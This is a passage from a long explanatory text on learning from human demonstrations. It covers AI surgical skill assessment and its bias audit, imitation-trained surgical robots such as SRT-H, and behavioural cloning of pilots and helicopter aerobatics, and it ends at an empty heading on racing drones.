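In *Exploring Pre-training Across Domains for Few-Shot Surgical Skill Assessment*, Anastasiou, Caramalau and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on 33 videos of real prostate operations. Their model distinguished higher-scoring performances from lower-scoring ones with 60% accuracy when given one example of each, 66% with two and 74% with five. They had first trained it on unlabelled surgical video, and 3.5 hours of similar suturing on kidneys generally led to better results than 206 hours of training exercises on pigs.

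Eight surgeons performed all the operations in that dataset, and the researchers drew the examples at random. Many test videos therefore probably showed a surgeon who also appeared in the examples, so accuracy on new surgeons could be lower than 74%.

General-purpose AI models need no examples from any surgeon, but the ones tested so far have rated skill poorly. *How to "train" a surgeon?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called SurgKnowBench and had 17 models rate gallbladder removals on a five-point scale. The best agreement with human raters was 0.14, where 0 is chance level. Always giving the most common score would have produced an average error of 0.63 points. The lowest error from any model was 0.64, and that model's agreement with the raters was zero. The commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were both small and inexpensive. Maier (2026), in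 *How to Train a Surgeon?*, notes that the most capable current models were also missing from a second stage, in which models could search a surgical library. The results may therefore understate what general models can do now.

A specialized system did better on data from the same source. The Chinese news site 科学网 (2026) reports in *研究人员推出智能手术技能评估系统* that a team in Guangzhou and Shenzhen built DeepSkill, which tracks instruments in ordinary keyhole surgery video and rates their movements. Its developers tested it on HeiChole, the public collection that also supplied the skill ratings in SurgKnowBench. They report that its scores agreed well with those of senior experts and that it remained accurate across medical centres.

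### An audit at three hospitals

A model can be accurate on average and still misjudge some surgeons more often than others. In *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences in SAIS, a system that classifies short video clips of robotic surgery as showing low or high skill.

The clips showed surgeons sewing the bladder to the urethra during prostate removals. Trained raters had labelled each clip without being told how experienced the surgeon was. They judged needle handling by how often the surgeon had to adjust their grip on the needle, and needle driving by how smoothly the needle went through the tissue. If raters disagreed, the lowest score counted.

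SAIS learned from 78 operations by 19 surgeons at the University of Southern California (USC). The researchers tested it on other USC operations, on 60 operations by 18 surgeons at St. Antonius Hospital in Germany, and on 20 by five surgeons at Houston Methodist Hospital. They used "underskilling" to mean rating good work as poor and "overskilling" to mean rating poor work as good. They measured underskilling by the share of SAIS's low-skill ratings that were correct in each group of surgeons, and treated any difference between groups as bias.

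| Skill and hospital | Groups compared | Correct low verdicts, first group | Correct low verdicts, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle driving, USC | Novices and experts | 85% | 75% |
| Needle driving, Houston | Novices and experts | 57% | 80% |
| Needle handling, USC | Novices and experts | 71% | 75% |
| Needle handling, St. Antonius | Smaller and larger prostates | 80% | 93% |
| Needle handling, Houston | Smaller and larger prostates | 73% | 88% |

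SAIS's low ratings for needle driving were less reliable for experts at USC and for novices in Houston, so an audit at either hospital alone would have given a misleading picture of whom it disadvantages. The differences by prostate size are a concern too, since surgeons often have little say in which patients they operate on. Kiyasseh and colleagues also found that rates of overskilling differed across groups. When they tried SAIS on medical students practising in a laboratory, its low ratings were less reliable for men.

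The 57% figure for novices in Houston may reflect one person's style rather than inexperience, because the paper's supplement lists only one surgeon in that group. The supplement also shows that Kiyasseh and colleagues divided the USC data by video, not by surgeon. In one of the ten rounds of testing, all 19 surgeons appeared in the training set. The USC results therefore mostly cover surgeons the model had seen in training, while the results from the other two hospitals cover new ones.

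The measure can also differ between groups that SAIS treats identically. Suppose SAIS correctly classifies 80% of high-skill clips and 80% of low-skill clips. Its low-skill verdicts will be correct 80% of the time in a group where half the clips show low skill, but only 57% of the time in a group where a quarter do. A surgeon in the second group still has reason to complain, because a low-skill verdict is less likely to be true, but the cause would be the group's better work, not a fault in how the system reads its videos. Kiyasseh and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in performance is not always evidence of bias.

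They also checked whether SAIS was using signs of experience as a substitute for skill. After they adjusted for the number of operations each surgeon had performed, SAIS's output still predicted the raters' labels. The differences between groups also remained when they retrained the model on equal numbers of clips from novices and experts.

Their remedy, TWIX, has human experts mark which frames of a clip matter for judging the skill. The network then learns to predict those marks along with the rating, which should discourage it from relying on irrelevant parts of the video. The researchers measured success by the change in the share of correct verdicts for the worst-off group. For low verdicts on needle driving at USC, that share rose by a relative 32% when they grouped surgeons by experience, although another passage gives 20%. For needle handling, it rose by only 2%. At St. Antonius,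 needle driving improved by 1% when they grouped surgeons by prostate size, and some results in Houston got worse.

TWIX had one clear advantage over the alternatives. For needle handling at USC, it made both low and high verdicts more reliable for the worst-off groups, by an average of 3.0% and 4.0%. Giving SAIS additional training data improved low verdicts by 3.7% but made high verdicts 6.7% less reliable. Training it first on other surgical videos improved low verdicts by 7.7% but worsened high ones by 7.0%. A hospital that corrected only the unfair low ratings might therefore approve more poor work.

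Kiyasseh and colleagues recommended that developers check for bias at several hospitals, and said that a trial in live use would be needed to show whether these differences harm surgeons. They could not examine race or ethnicity because they had too few surgeons. *AI System Reads Surgical Videos to Predict Patient Recovery*, from Cedars-Sinai, reports that a later system associated with Andrew Hung, a co-author of the audit, can forecast how patients recover from prostate surgery as well as human experts' annotations can. The announcement of DeepSkill reports stable accuracy across medical centres but does not break the results down by group of surgeons, so it does not resolve the question of bias that the SAIS audit raised.

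### What "expert" means in the labels

Researchers use at least four definitions of a surgical expert:

| Basis | Example | Who counts as an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | JIGSAWS | Someone with over 100 hours of experience |
| Caseload | The SAIS audit | Someone who has performed over 100 robotic operations |
| Position | Yanik and colleagues, keyhole suturing | A surgeon, as opposed to a resident |
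| Raters' scores | Anastasiou and colleagues | Whoever gave a performance that scored 25 or more out of 30 |

The first three describe a surgeon's career, while the fourth describes a single performance. A surgeon with 5,000 operations who tears the tissue is still labeled an expert by caseload, and a model trained on that label learns to treat the tear as expert work. Labels based on experience also give every recording of a surgeon the same value, so a model can predict the label by recognizing the surgeon.

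Raters' scores avoid this problem but depend on the rater and the comparison group. Two raters who scored the same LASANA suturing videos gave averages of 12.1 and 14.5 out of 20, so Funke and colleagues had to rescale the scores to make them comparable. Anastasiou and colleagues used videos of trained surgeons, whose performances therefore all scored between 19 and 30. They split these into "proficient" and "expert" at 25, partly to get groups of similar size. The same performance could therefore be labelled expert in a dataset of students but only proficient in one of consultants.

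In a study from late 2026, surgeons' instrument movements predicted their experience much better than their results. STITCHES's *Robot motion data predicts surgeon experience* (2026) summarizes the paper, by Ballo, Billato, Filicori and colleagues in *Annals of Surgery*, which analysed 234 robotic gallbladder dissections. A model using only the movements scored 0.97 out of 1 at separating attending surgeons, who are fully qualified, from trainees. It scored 0.72 at predicting outcomes, the same as a model using only clinical details. Combining the two raised the score to 0.75.

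If these scores are AUCs, as is usual, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 0.97 means the model would rank a randomly chosen attending above a randomly chosen trainee 97% of the time. STITCHES does not report how many surgeons performed the dissections or whether any of them appeared in both training and testing. If a few people performed most of them, the model could have reached 0.97 largely by recognizing those people. Recognizing surgeons would inflate the outcome scores less, because the same surgeon's patients can have different outcomes.

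Skill may still matter despite the lower score for outcomes. Outcomes also depend on the patient's health and on chance, which limits how well any record of the surgeon's movements could predict them. Evidently, movements can identify an attending surgeon almost perfectly without predicting much about how the patient will do. Studies of human surgeons have examined the link between rated skill and complications more directly.

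Motion data can also miss the harm a movement causes. When surgeons in JIGSAWS pulled a needle through, Hu and colleagues' motion network often raised its rating, apparently because the pull was smooth. The video network lowered its rating at the same moments, when the material was visibly stretched and at risk of tearing. An engineer who used a motion-based rating to choose demonstrations for a robot could therefore select smooth pulls that damage tissue.

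## Surgical robots and the people who trained them

A robot that learns by imitation copies whoever held the controls, so it matters who that was. One research assistant recorded nearly all of the dataset used to train SRT-H, the system that clipped and cut eight pig gallbladders without a failure. Several news reports said incorrectly that it had learned from surgeons.

### From instructions to movement

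Clipping and cutting takes 17 steps. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on the left tube and cuts it, then does the same to the right tube. After each clip and cut, the instrument returns to a fixed home position. Kim and colleagues, who built SRT-H, point out that the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. A robot that got each step right 97% of the time would complete all 17 only 60% of the time. To finish nine times out of ten, it would need to get each step right 99.4% of the time.

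SRT-H divides the work between two networks:

1. Every three seconds, a high-level policy takes the five most recent images from the surgical camera and chooses the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube.
2. It also judges whether something has gone wrong. If so, it sets a correction flag and picks one of 18 corrective instructions, such as moving the left gripper closer to the operator.
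3. A low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is set, and the ordinary one if not. From this and the current camera images, it generates about two seconds of movement.
4. The robot carries out part of that movement, and the low-level policy plans again.

Both networks learned by imitation. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, the high-level policy chose the right step 97% of the time and set the flag correctly 95% of the time. It picked the right correction 70% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. At one decision every three seconds, 97% accuracy means a wrong step about once every 100 seconds. The next decision can reverse most of these mistakes, as long as no clip has closed on the wrong tube in the meantime.

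A surgeon can also overrule the high-level policy by speaking, because the instructions are in ordinary language. Nobody had to during the tests, though people did reload clips and change instruments whenever the robot paused for them.

### Practising mistakes on purpose

To keep the robot's errors from compounding, Hansen and colleagues had their operators start some of the ImitateCholec demonstrations with the instruments in the wrong place and then correct the error. Of the 18,343 demonstrations in the dataset, 5,155 (28%) are recovery demonstrations of this kind.

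During training, the correction flag was on for recovery demonstrations and off for the rest, so the low-level policy learned to associate corrective instructions with corrective movements. Videos by Kim and colleagues show the robot overshooting a tube, missing the gallbladder and starting to clip both tubes at once. Each time, the high-level policy issued a correction and the robot recovered. The team also used a form of DAgger to improve the high-level policy's instructions. This is much easier than using DAgger for movements, because a person only has to name the right instruction, not work out the exact motion.

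To record recovery demonstrations, someone has to guess how the robot will fail. In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Axel Krieger, who led the research at Johns Hopkins University, said that the job makes you "a bit of a robot whisperer". The recordings cover the mistakes his team thought of. All of them start with a misplaced instrument and none with a torn duct or a bleeding artery, so the robot has learned to correct its aim but not to deal with an injury.

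### The comparison with one surgeon

The researchers also compared SRT-H with an expert surgeon. They altered the instruments so that the clips and scissors moved but didn't clip or cut anything, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same tissue. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the robot moved its instruments less than the surgeon did, and more smoothly, but was nearly 41% slower.

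The difference in speed is not very informative. Krieger told Science Friday that the comparison was small and that his team ran the robot slowly so that someone could step in if needed. The robot's smoothness does not prove much either, since a smooth movement can still overstretch tissue, as the JIGSAWS needle pulls showed. The clips were disabled, so the comparison could not test whether the surgeon's clips or the robot's would have held.

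### Surgeons in the news, assistants in the dataset

Musto, in *A robot might perform your next surgery*, wrote that the robot had watched Johns Hopkins surgeons perform the procedure on pig cadavers. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* also reported that the robot learned from videos of Johns Hopkins surgeons. Krieger told Science Friday that the technique lets a system "watch expert surgeons perform these steps", although he may have been describing imitation learning in general.

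Hansen and colleagues report that a surgical resident with extensive experience of the operation trained the two non-clinical research assistants who made the recordings. One assistant recorded 17,195 demonstrations, or 94% of the total, and worked on 31 of the 34 gallbladders. This imbalance lowers the effective sample size estimated earlier from about four to about two. Krywko (2025), in *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot*, came closer than the other reports to identifying who made the recordings, crediting "a trained research assistant".

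The assistants had few surgical decisions to make. Before recording began, the team had separated the tissue around each gallbladder until both tubes were clearly visible, a standard safety check called the critical view of safety. A third robot arm held the organ almost vertical. Lines and boxes in the operator's headset marked where the tubes should lie and where the instruments should start. The protocol fixed the order of the clips and roughly where each one went.

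The protocol also identifies the tubes by position. The left tube is "typically" the cystic duct and the right the artery, and the robot's instructions refer only to left and right. The robot can therefore complete the sequence without distinguishing a duct from an artery, which a surgeon has to do before cutting either.

Some of the recorded behaviour differed from the operators' natural technique. To keep the tissue intact for the next repetition, the operators closed the scissors fully only in the last recording of each cut. For the other recordings, the researchers added the closing movement afterwards by interpolating linearly from the jaws' last recorded opening to fully shut. From the ninth gallbladder onwards, they also had the operators pull back the gallbladder's neck one step earlier, partly because they expected this to help the robot succeed.

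SRT-H therefore seems to have copied a standardized protocol carried out by people who were good with the controls. Surgeons' knowledge entered the protocol through the resident's teaching and through a 2021 consensus among surgeons, which the researchers used to name the steps. That knowledge can be written down in advance, but the recordings contain little of the judgement surgeons need to recognize when a case does not fit the protocol.

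This may have been a better way to teach a fixed sequence than recording ten surgeons. Mandlekar and colleagues' robots learned more from one experienced operator than from a mixed group of six, and the assistants could spend hours on repetitions that few surgeons would have time for. But the robot has nothing to copy when the sequence no longer applies. Hansen and colleagues left out the roughly 10% of organs with abnormal anatomy, such as a crossing or branching artery, so no recording shows anyone deciding which structure to free first or whether it is safe to continue.

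### Adding video to demonstrations on a model

SurgVIL, from August 2026, tries to make up for missing recordings with ordinary surgical video. Chen and colleagues recorded 700 demonstrations of cutting a tube on an artificial gallbladder, in which the robot logged its own movements. They then added 700 video clips of real pig tissue and used software to estimate how the scissors had moved. They tried this with three kinds of policy: ACT, a fairly small network trained from scratch; π0, a general-purpose robot model; and GR00T-H, a general model further trained on surgical recordings. The table gives successes out of 20 attempts before and after they added the video.

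| Policy | Artificial gallbladder | Normal pig tissue | Abnormal pig tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 16 → 17 | 3 → 14 | 3 → 10 |
| π0 | 10 → 13 | 0 → 7 | 2 → 4 |
| GR00T-H | 16 → 14 | 4 → 11 | 5 → 10 |

Without the video, the policies often misjudged depth or targeted the wrong tube. Even with it, the best policy failed in 6 of 20 attempts on normal tissue and in half of its attempts on abnormal tissue.

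"Abnormal" here means that the duct and artery had swapped sides or that the team had not fully exposed them. These cases are useful for testing whether a policy has learned to go by position, but they differ from the crossing and branching arteries that Hansen and colleagues excluded. The clips of pig tissue also came from ImitateCholec, and so from the same two assistants. The robot had recorded the true movements for those clips, but Chen and colleagues set that data aside to simulate working with ordinary video. They did not train a comparison policy on the true movements, which would have shown how much performance was lost by using estimates.

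Their second task was picking up a needle, and for this they took 500 clips from public collections of da Vinci video, one of which consists of prostate operations. They also ran two controls. To check whether any extra data would have helped, they doubled the number of demonstrations on the artificial suture pad instead of adding video. To check whether seeing real tissue was enough, they added the video but set every estimated movement to zero. These are the successes out of 60, combining the three kinds of policy:

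| Training data | Suture pad | Pig liver and gallbladder | Chicken breast with fake blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations on the pad | 48 | 11 | 6 |
| 1,000 demonstrations on the pad | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 500 on the pad, 500 videos with movements set to zero | 43 | 11 | 9 |
| 500 on the pad, 500 videos with estimated movements | 44 | 25 | 12 |

More training data from the pad did not improve results on real tissue and may have worsened them, so the gain on pig tissue did not come from the amount of data. On chicken, the rise from 6 to 12 could be due to chance, but a second set of policies, which also received the needle's starting position, improved from 11 to 22.

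The control with zero movements is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues conclude that exposure to realistic images explains little of the improvement. But a policy trained on zero-movement labels learns to hold still whenever it sees real tissue. The control shows that estimated movements are much better than false ones, but it may underestimate what the images could contribute by themselves. Chen and colleagues ran neither control for cutting, where the gains were larger.

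The estimates helped even though they placed the scissors an average of 9.5 millimetres from their true position. The policy learns from the change in position between frames, so a constant error cancels out. If the software always places the scissors nine millimetres too deep, it still measures a one-millimetre movement correctly.

### Broad surgical training

GR00T-H comes from the same project as Open-H-Embodiment, Nelson and colleagues' large collection of medical robot recordings. The needle results agree with their finding that broad surgical training makes a policy less fragile when conditions change. After training only on the suture pad, GR00T-H picked up the needle from pig tissue 8 times out of 20, compared with once for ACT and twice for π0. It had almost no advantage in cutting, with four successes on normal tissue to ACT's three.

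*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested GR00T-H on a simulated rabbit operation. The policy had to lift the appendix, move the other instrument into position and close its jaws on the tissue. GR00T-H lifted the appendix in half of its 16 attempts but never completed the sequence, while a smaller policy trained for the task completed it in 81% of attempts. The comparison favoured the smaller policy, which received the current stage of the operation as an input, while GR00T-H did not. The simulated robot was also a pair of general-purpose arms holding ordinary surgical instruments, unlike the da Vinci and Versius robots in Open-H-Embodiment. Training on a dataset like this, even one collected from 50 institutions, may not prepare a model for a new robot.

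### What an organ on a bench leaves out

All eight gallbladders used to test SRT-H came from dead pigs. A detached gallbladder does not bleed or move with the animal's breathing, and other organs do not slide in front of it. In the recordings, a clamp on the end of the duct stopped bile from leaking, and a rack supported the organ to keep it from tearing. Krieger described the pigs as healthy, but people usually have their gallbladders removed because of gallstones or infection, which may make the tissue harder to handle.

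Kim and colleagues added red dye to imitate blood, and the robot still performed well. This tested whether it could handle an unfamiliar colour. A bleeding artery would also keep covering the view with blood, hide the clip, and limit how long the robot could spend correcting its aim.

Tests outside the body also cannot measure what happens to a patient after surgery. A clip on a dead organ counts as a success if it looks right, but a clip in a living person has to hold against pressure for days, and a leak may appear only after the patient has gone home. Mistakes also do more harm in a living patient, so a policy that recovers from most of its errors could be good enough for bench tests but still unacceptable for surgery.

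Cosmos reports that an earlier Johns Hopkins robot, STAR, stitched bowel in four live pigs in 2022, but it needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan. In July 2025, Krieger said his team would next try SRT-H on live pigs.

### Surgeons' own hands, and live rabbits

Another group has since tested a policy trained on demonstrations by surgeons in live animals. Krywko reports that Kim had been "begging" Intuitive Surgical for motion data from its da Vinci robots. The company refused, apparently because it feared that competitors would use the data to copy the machine. Kim suggested putting motion sensors on hand-held instruments instead.

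Yee and colleagues built such a sensor. It clips onto the part of the instrument that stays outside the body and measures the instrument's angle, its depth and how far its jaws are open. In tests, its depth error was 1.4 millimetres. Operations done by hand could supply many demonstrations, because surgeons in the United States performed about three quarters of keyhole abdominal operations that way between 2012 and 2019.

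The team recorded 849 demonstrations of removing the appendix on four live rabbits, a little over two hours in total. Like the assistants at Johns Hopkins, they rehearsed the cut many times without making it. They divided each animal's appendix only once, so at most four of the 849 demonstrations show live tissue being cut. The policy then used two robot arms and an electric cutting instrument to operate on four other rabbits. It completed three of the operations in 15 to 34 seconds each. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped one arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

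The surgeon also pressed a key to move the policy from one stage of the operation to the next. The researchers had trained a network to do this from the video, much as SRT-H's high-level policy does, but it did not carry over to new animals as the policy's movements did. In the live rabbits it matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time, about what guessing among the four stages would achieve. It had also failed on dead rabbits with the real robot, usually jumping to the final stage within about ten seconds, so living tissue cannot be the only cause. Yee and colleagues blame the change of camera.

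Some researchers would leave that decision with the surgeon anyway. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tests several general-purpose imitation policies on following the suture, in which an assistant manages the thread while the surgeon sews. It concludes that this kind of help is a feasible target for imitation learning. A robot in this role needs to copy a competent assistant, so recordings by non-surgeons are less of a compromise.

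Yee and colleagues also tested whether training on dead tissue prepares a policy for live tissue. They trained one version from scratch on the live recordings and another that had first learned from 533 demonstrations on dead rabbits. With a quarter of the live data, the earlier training reduced the error in predicting the surgeon's movements from 1.41 to 1.22. With all the live data, the two versions had almost equal errors, 1.17 and 1.16. The researchers conclude that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue, but they never tested a policy trained only on dead tissue in a live rabbit. Their comparison supports the weaker claim that training on dead tissue adds little once there are enough live recordings.

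The same paper shows that prediction error is also a poor guide to surgical performance. When the researchers let more of the image network adapt to the demonstrations, its error on recordings not used for training fell from 0.152 to 0.142. But in simulated operations, the share of attempts in which the robot forced an instrument more than a centimetre away from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. The researchers also withheld the current opening of the jaws from the policy, because with that information it learned to keep closing them simply because they were closed. This is an example of the copycat problem.

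All four rabbits, including the one whose operation the surgeon had completed by hand, survived the week of observation without visible problems. The follow-up therefore showed no sign that the robot did worse than a person, but four animals are far too few to detect a complication that affects one patient in fifty.

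## Pilots, from cloned flights to racing drones

A flight simulator avoids most of the difficulties of surgery, since a pilot can repeat the same flight as often as needed and nobody gets hurt if the program trained to copy the pilot crashes. In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues used a simulator for an early experiment in behavioural cloning, more than thirty years before SRT-H first operated on a gallbladder.

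### Three pilots, thirty flights each

Three people each flew the simulated aircraft 30 times, using a mouse as the control stick and keys for the thrust and flaps. The flight plan had seven stages: take off, level out, turn right, turn left, line up with the runway, descend and land. The simulator saved each control change along with the state of the aircraft, which gave about 90,000 records in all.

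The researchers trained a separate clone for each pilot instead of mixing the pilots' data. Sammut (1996) explains in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* that pilots can fly the same plan in different ways. One may hold a steady height by adjusting the throttle, and another by raising and lowering the nose with the stick. A clone trained on both pilots might have corrected the same error twice, first with the throttle and then with the stick.

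Each clone consisted of decision trees, which chose an action by testing the aircraft's state in a series of steps. A clone had one tree for each of four controls in each of seven stages, or 28 in total. In one pilot's clone, the take-off tree for the elevators, which tilt the nose up or down, had only two tests. If the nose was more than 4 degrees above the horizon, the clone kept the stick level. If it was lower and the plane was moving, the clone pulled back hard.

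People take time to react, so the researchers paired each action with the state of the aircraft a moment earlier and delayed the clone's actions by the same amount. The delay usually made the take-off rule overshoot 4 degrees and reach about 11, close to the pilot's figure.

Hand-written code determined when one stage ended and the next began, so the clones learned how to make a turn but not when to start it. The surgeon who pressed a key to move the rabbit robot to its next stage made the same kind of decision.

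### The clean-up effect

The clones flew very smoothly, without many of the unnecessary corrections their pilots had made in the recorded flights. Researchers call this the clean-up effect. It had appeared in an earlier pole-balancing experiment, and it appeared again when Urbančič and Bratko cloned people operating a simulated container crane.

Sammut attributes the effect to pruning, which removes the branches of a decision tree that rest on too little data. Suppose the nose is below 4 degrees in 100 take-off records, and the pilot pulled back hard in 85 of them, pulled back gently in 10 and pushed forward by mistake in 5. An unpruned tree may keep splitting these records until it finds something the five mistakes happen to share, such as the amount of fuel left, and then repeat the mistake whenever that recurs. A pruned tree chooses the most common action, pulling back hard, every time.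 A low-temperature chess model drops the random blunders in its training games for the same reason.

Pruning may not fully explain this result, however. The autopilot set each control to the average of its recent commands, which would have smoothed the flight whatever the rules were. The researchers also pruned each tree until the clone could no longer fly properly, then kept the smallest version that worked. They therefore selected rules by how well the clone flew as well as by how closely the rules matched the pilot.

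A smoother flight is also not necessarily a better one, because pruning leaves a pilot's consistent mistakes in place.

### Turbulence and unfamiliar turns

According to Sammut, neither the flight clones nor the crane clones could handle much variation in how the task started or much disturbance along the way. In calm air, a pilot who has reached the right height and heading has nothing more to do, so the recordings contain few examples of pilots getting back on course.

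In 1994, Arentz produced more robust clones by adding random turbulence to the simulator while people recorded their flights. The turbulence pushed the aircraft off course and the pilots brought it back. The recordings therefore included recoveries, and unlike the operators who trained SRT-H, Arentz and the pilots didn't have to guess what mistakes the clone would make.

Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, point to a deeper weakness. A rule that links situations directly to actions leaves out each action's purpose, so the clone has no basis for choosing an action in a completely new situation. The size of the rules suggests the same problem. An earlier clone needed 8,542 lines of code to summarize 8,428 records of the approach and landing. Bain and Sammut estimate that counting lines overstates the size by a factor of less than two, but even half as many lines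 would be closer to a list of cases than to a general skill.

Their alternative separately learns what the pilot is aiming for at each point, such as a certain nose angle at a given height and distance from the runway, and what effect each control has. It needed only 680 lines and five flights for the same stage, instead of the older method's 30 flights. It approached the runway reasonably well but, unlike the older clone, could not yet land.

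Later clones of this type did better. In 2003, Isaac and Sammut, in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, reused learned manoeuvres on a route that included new ones. A year later, Šuc, Bratko and Sammut, in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, had three pilots fly a simulated training aircraft around a circuit of left turns, passing through eight square "windows" in the sky. From these flights, their program learned that the further the next window lies to one side, the more steeply the pilot banks towards it. The simplest controller they built on this idea used

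bank angle = 1.8 × angle to the next window.

A window 10 degrees to the left therefore calls for an 18-degree bank to the left.

Šuc and colleagues took ten clones that had completed the original circuit and tested them under conditions absent from the recordings. In turbulence, all ten completed the circuit at least partly. Eight did the same on a new route with a climbing right turn, which no pilot had demonstrated. Partial completion meant landing successfully after flying through at least five windows and missing the others by less than 100 feet. The clones could turn right because the rule works the same way in both directions.

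The researchers contributed a good deal to this success by choosing which variables the rules should describe and filling in the exact numbers at random within the limits the learned rules set. Of 50 such versions, 27 completed all or part of the original circuit, and the ten clones used in the harder tests had all completed it fully. The simple controller also flew well when the researchers replaced 1.8 with 3. A rule that works with such different numbers probably contains little of any one pilot's technique, which may be why it generalizes so well to new routes.

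The learned rules did preserve one difference between pilots. The rule learned from a more experienced pilot took flap position into account when setting the nose angle, while a simpler rule from other flights did not. But Šuc and colleagues were testing whether the clones could fly, so their results don't show how well a rule learned from one pilot predicts another's actions.

### The path a helicopter pilot had in mind

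Another way to use recordings of a pilot's flights is to infer the path the pilot was trying to fly, then have a computer fly it. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) did this with radio-controlled helicopter aerobatics in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*. Their expert was Garett Oku, who could fly stunts even with helicopters he had never seen before, according to Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*.

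Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) give a fuller account in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*. For each manoeuvre they recorded about ten demonstrations and usually kept the best five. None was perfect, but the flaws differed between attempts. Averaging the helicopter's position at each moment would not remove these flaws, because the pilot flew some attempts faster than others. The average might also be a path no helicopter could follow.

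The researchers instead treated each attempt as a noisy copy of one hidden path:

yⱼ = z(τⱼ) + δⱼ + ωⱼ.

Here yⱼ is the helicopter's recorded state and control settings at moment *j* of an attempt, z is the intended path, and τⱼ is the point on that path that the record corresponds to. The term δⱼ is a slow, unintended drift in position, and ωⱼ is random error. The algorithm has to find both the path and the timing, so it alternates between them:

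1. It starts with a guess at the path, then stretches or compresses each attempt in time to match that guess as closely as possible. This technique, dynamic time warping, is also used in speech recognition.
2. It uses the aligned attempts to improve its estimates of the path and of the size of the errors. The path must roughly obey a model of how the helicopter moves.
3. It repeats these steps with the improved path.

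Suppose a pilot wants to make a short hop, passing through heights of 6, 10 and 6 metres at one-second intervals. The pilot makes three attempts and starts the second one a second late. These are the heights in metres:

| | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Second attempt | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Third attempt | 0 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
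| Average without alignment | 0 | 4.3 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Average after alignment | 0 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Without alignment, the average peaks at 8.3 metres, lower than the peak of any attempt. Moving the second attempt one second earlier makes the average match the intended path exactly, although the pilot never flew that path.

### When every attempt shares the same error

The errors in this example cancel because they differ between attempts, just as a vote removes only mistakes that the voters do not share. If the pilot had meant to reach 12 metres but tended to fall 2 metres short, the aligned average would still be 10 metres. With a random error of about 1 metre in each attempt, averaging a hundred attempts instead of three would reduce the uncertainty in the average from about 0.6 metres to 0.1, but the average would still be about 2 metres too low.

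Coates and colleagues assume that the drift and the random errors both average to zero. Their algorithm therefore treats anything common to all the attempts as intentional, even if it is only a habit, as the landing pilot's wide turn might have been.

The researchers dealt with some shared errors by telling the algorithm what the pilot wanted. A good flip stays in one place, but even an expert drifts while performing it. They added an artificial measurement that placed the helicopter at its starting position, with some uncertainty because a perfectly stationary flip is impossible. If the recordings put the helicopter 3 metres north of that position with a variance of 1, and the artificial measurement puts it at zero with a variance of 0.25, the artificial measurement gets four times the weight. The combined estimate is 3/5, or 0.6 metres north.

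Such advice resembles what an instructor would tell a novice pilot, and it supplies information about the goal that the recordings may lack. It wasn't always necessary, since the loops in the inferred path were rounder and more consistent than Oku's even though nobody had specified that loops should be round. His deviations from a round loop must have varied enough to cancel out.

### How the helicopter compared with its pilot

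Flying the path also required an accurate model of the helicopter's motion. The general model left out the air that the rotor stirs up, and during some stunts its prediction of vertical acceleration was wrong by up to three times the acceleration of gravity. The researchers used the aligned demonstrations to correct the model separately for each part of a manoeuvre. A computer on the ground then planned the next two seconds of flight, twenty times a second, to keep the helicopter close to the path.

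The helicopter could also learn from its own flights. In its first complete airshow, it was typically 3.29 metres from the intended path. This distance fell to 1.75 metres after the researchers added data from its autonomous flights to the model. The helicopter also performed the tic-toc, in which it swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum, on the first attempt. The team had repeatedly failed at this manoeuvre when using a path designed by hand.

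Coates and colleagues report that the computer-controlled helicopter flew better than Oku's demonstrations in every case. Their evidence is mostly graphs showing that it followed the inferred path more consistently than he did. That comparison favours the computer, which was steering towards that exact path, whereas Oku had only his own idea of the manoeuvre. The clearest numbers in the paper compare the new controller with the team's previous one. During repeated rolls, the helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 metres with the new controller and 4.6 metres with the old one.

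Oku agreed that the computer flew better than he could in his demonstrations. His opinion matters because the algorithm was supposed to recover what he intended, and when robots outperform people, researchers seldom ask the demonstrators whether they consider the result an improvement. He was not an independent judge, though, since he had built the helicopter and was working with the team.

The team also tested emergency landings with the engine off, in which the pilot uses the descent to keep the rotor spinning, then uses the rotor's energy to slow down just above the ground. The helicopter landed gently in all 25 attempts, a result compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%. For the final slowing, the researchers used their own knowledge of what a good landing requires to correct Oku's best demonstration, slowing it down so that the helicopter would finish with no forward speed.

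Another test involved a new task, a stunt called chaos in which a helicopter flips repeatedly in place while spinning rapidly about its vertical axis. Oku demonstrated only the flips. The researchers redesigned the controller to follow the tilt of the rotor regardless of where the tail pointed, and set a spin of 320 degrees per second. The helicopter performed the stunt, but this depended on engineers recognizing that chaos was a flip with a spin added.

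Wind caused less trouble than it had for the early flight clones. In winds of about 20 miles per hour, the helicopter completed some manoeuvres only because it kept replanning. During one tic-toc, the wind pushed it so far away that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back. It could recover without a demonstration from Oku of the same recovery, because it had a path to return to and a model of what its controls would do.

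All of these results depend on one expert having one path in mind. Combining flights by two pilots with different ideas of a manoeuvre would bring back the averaging problem.

### Racing drones without human teachers

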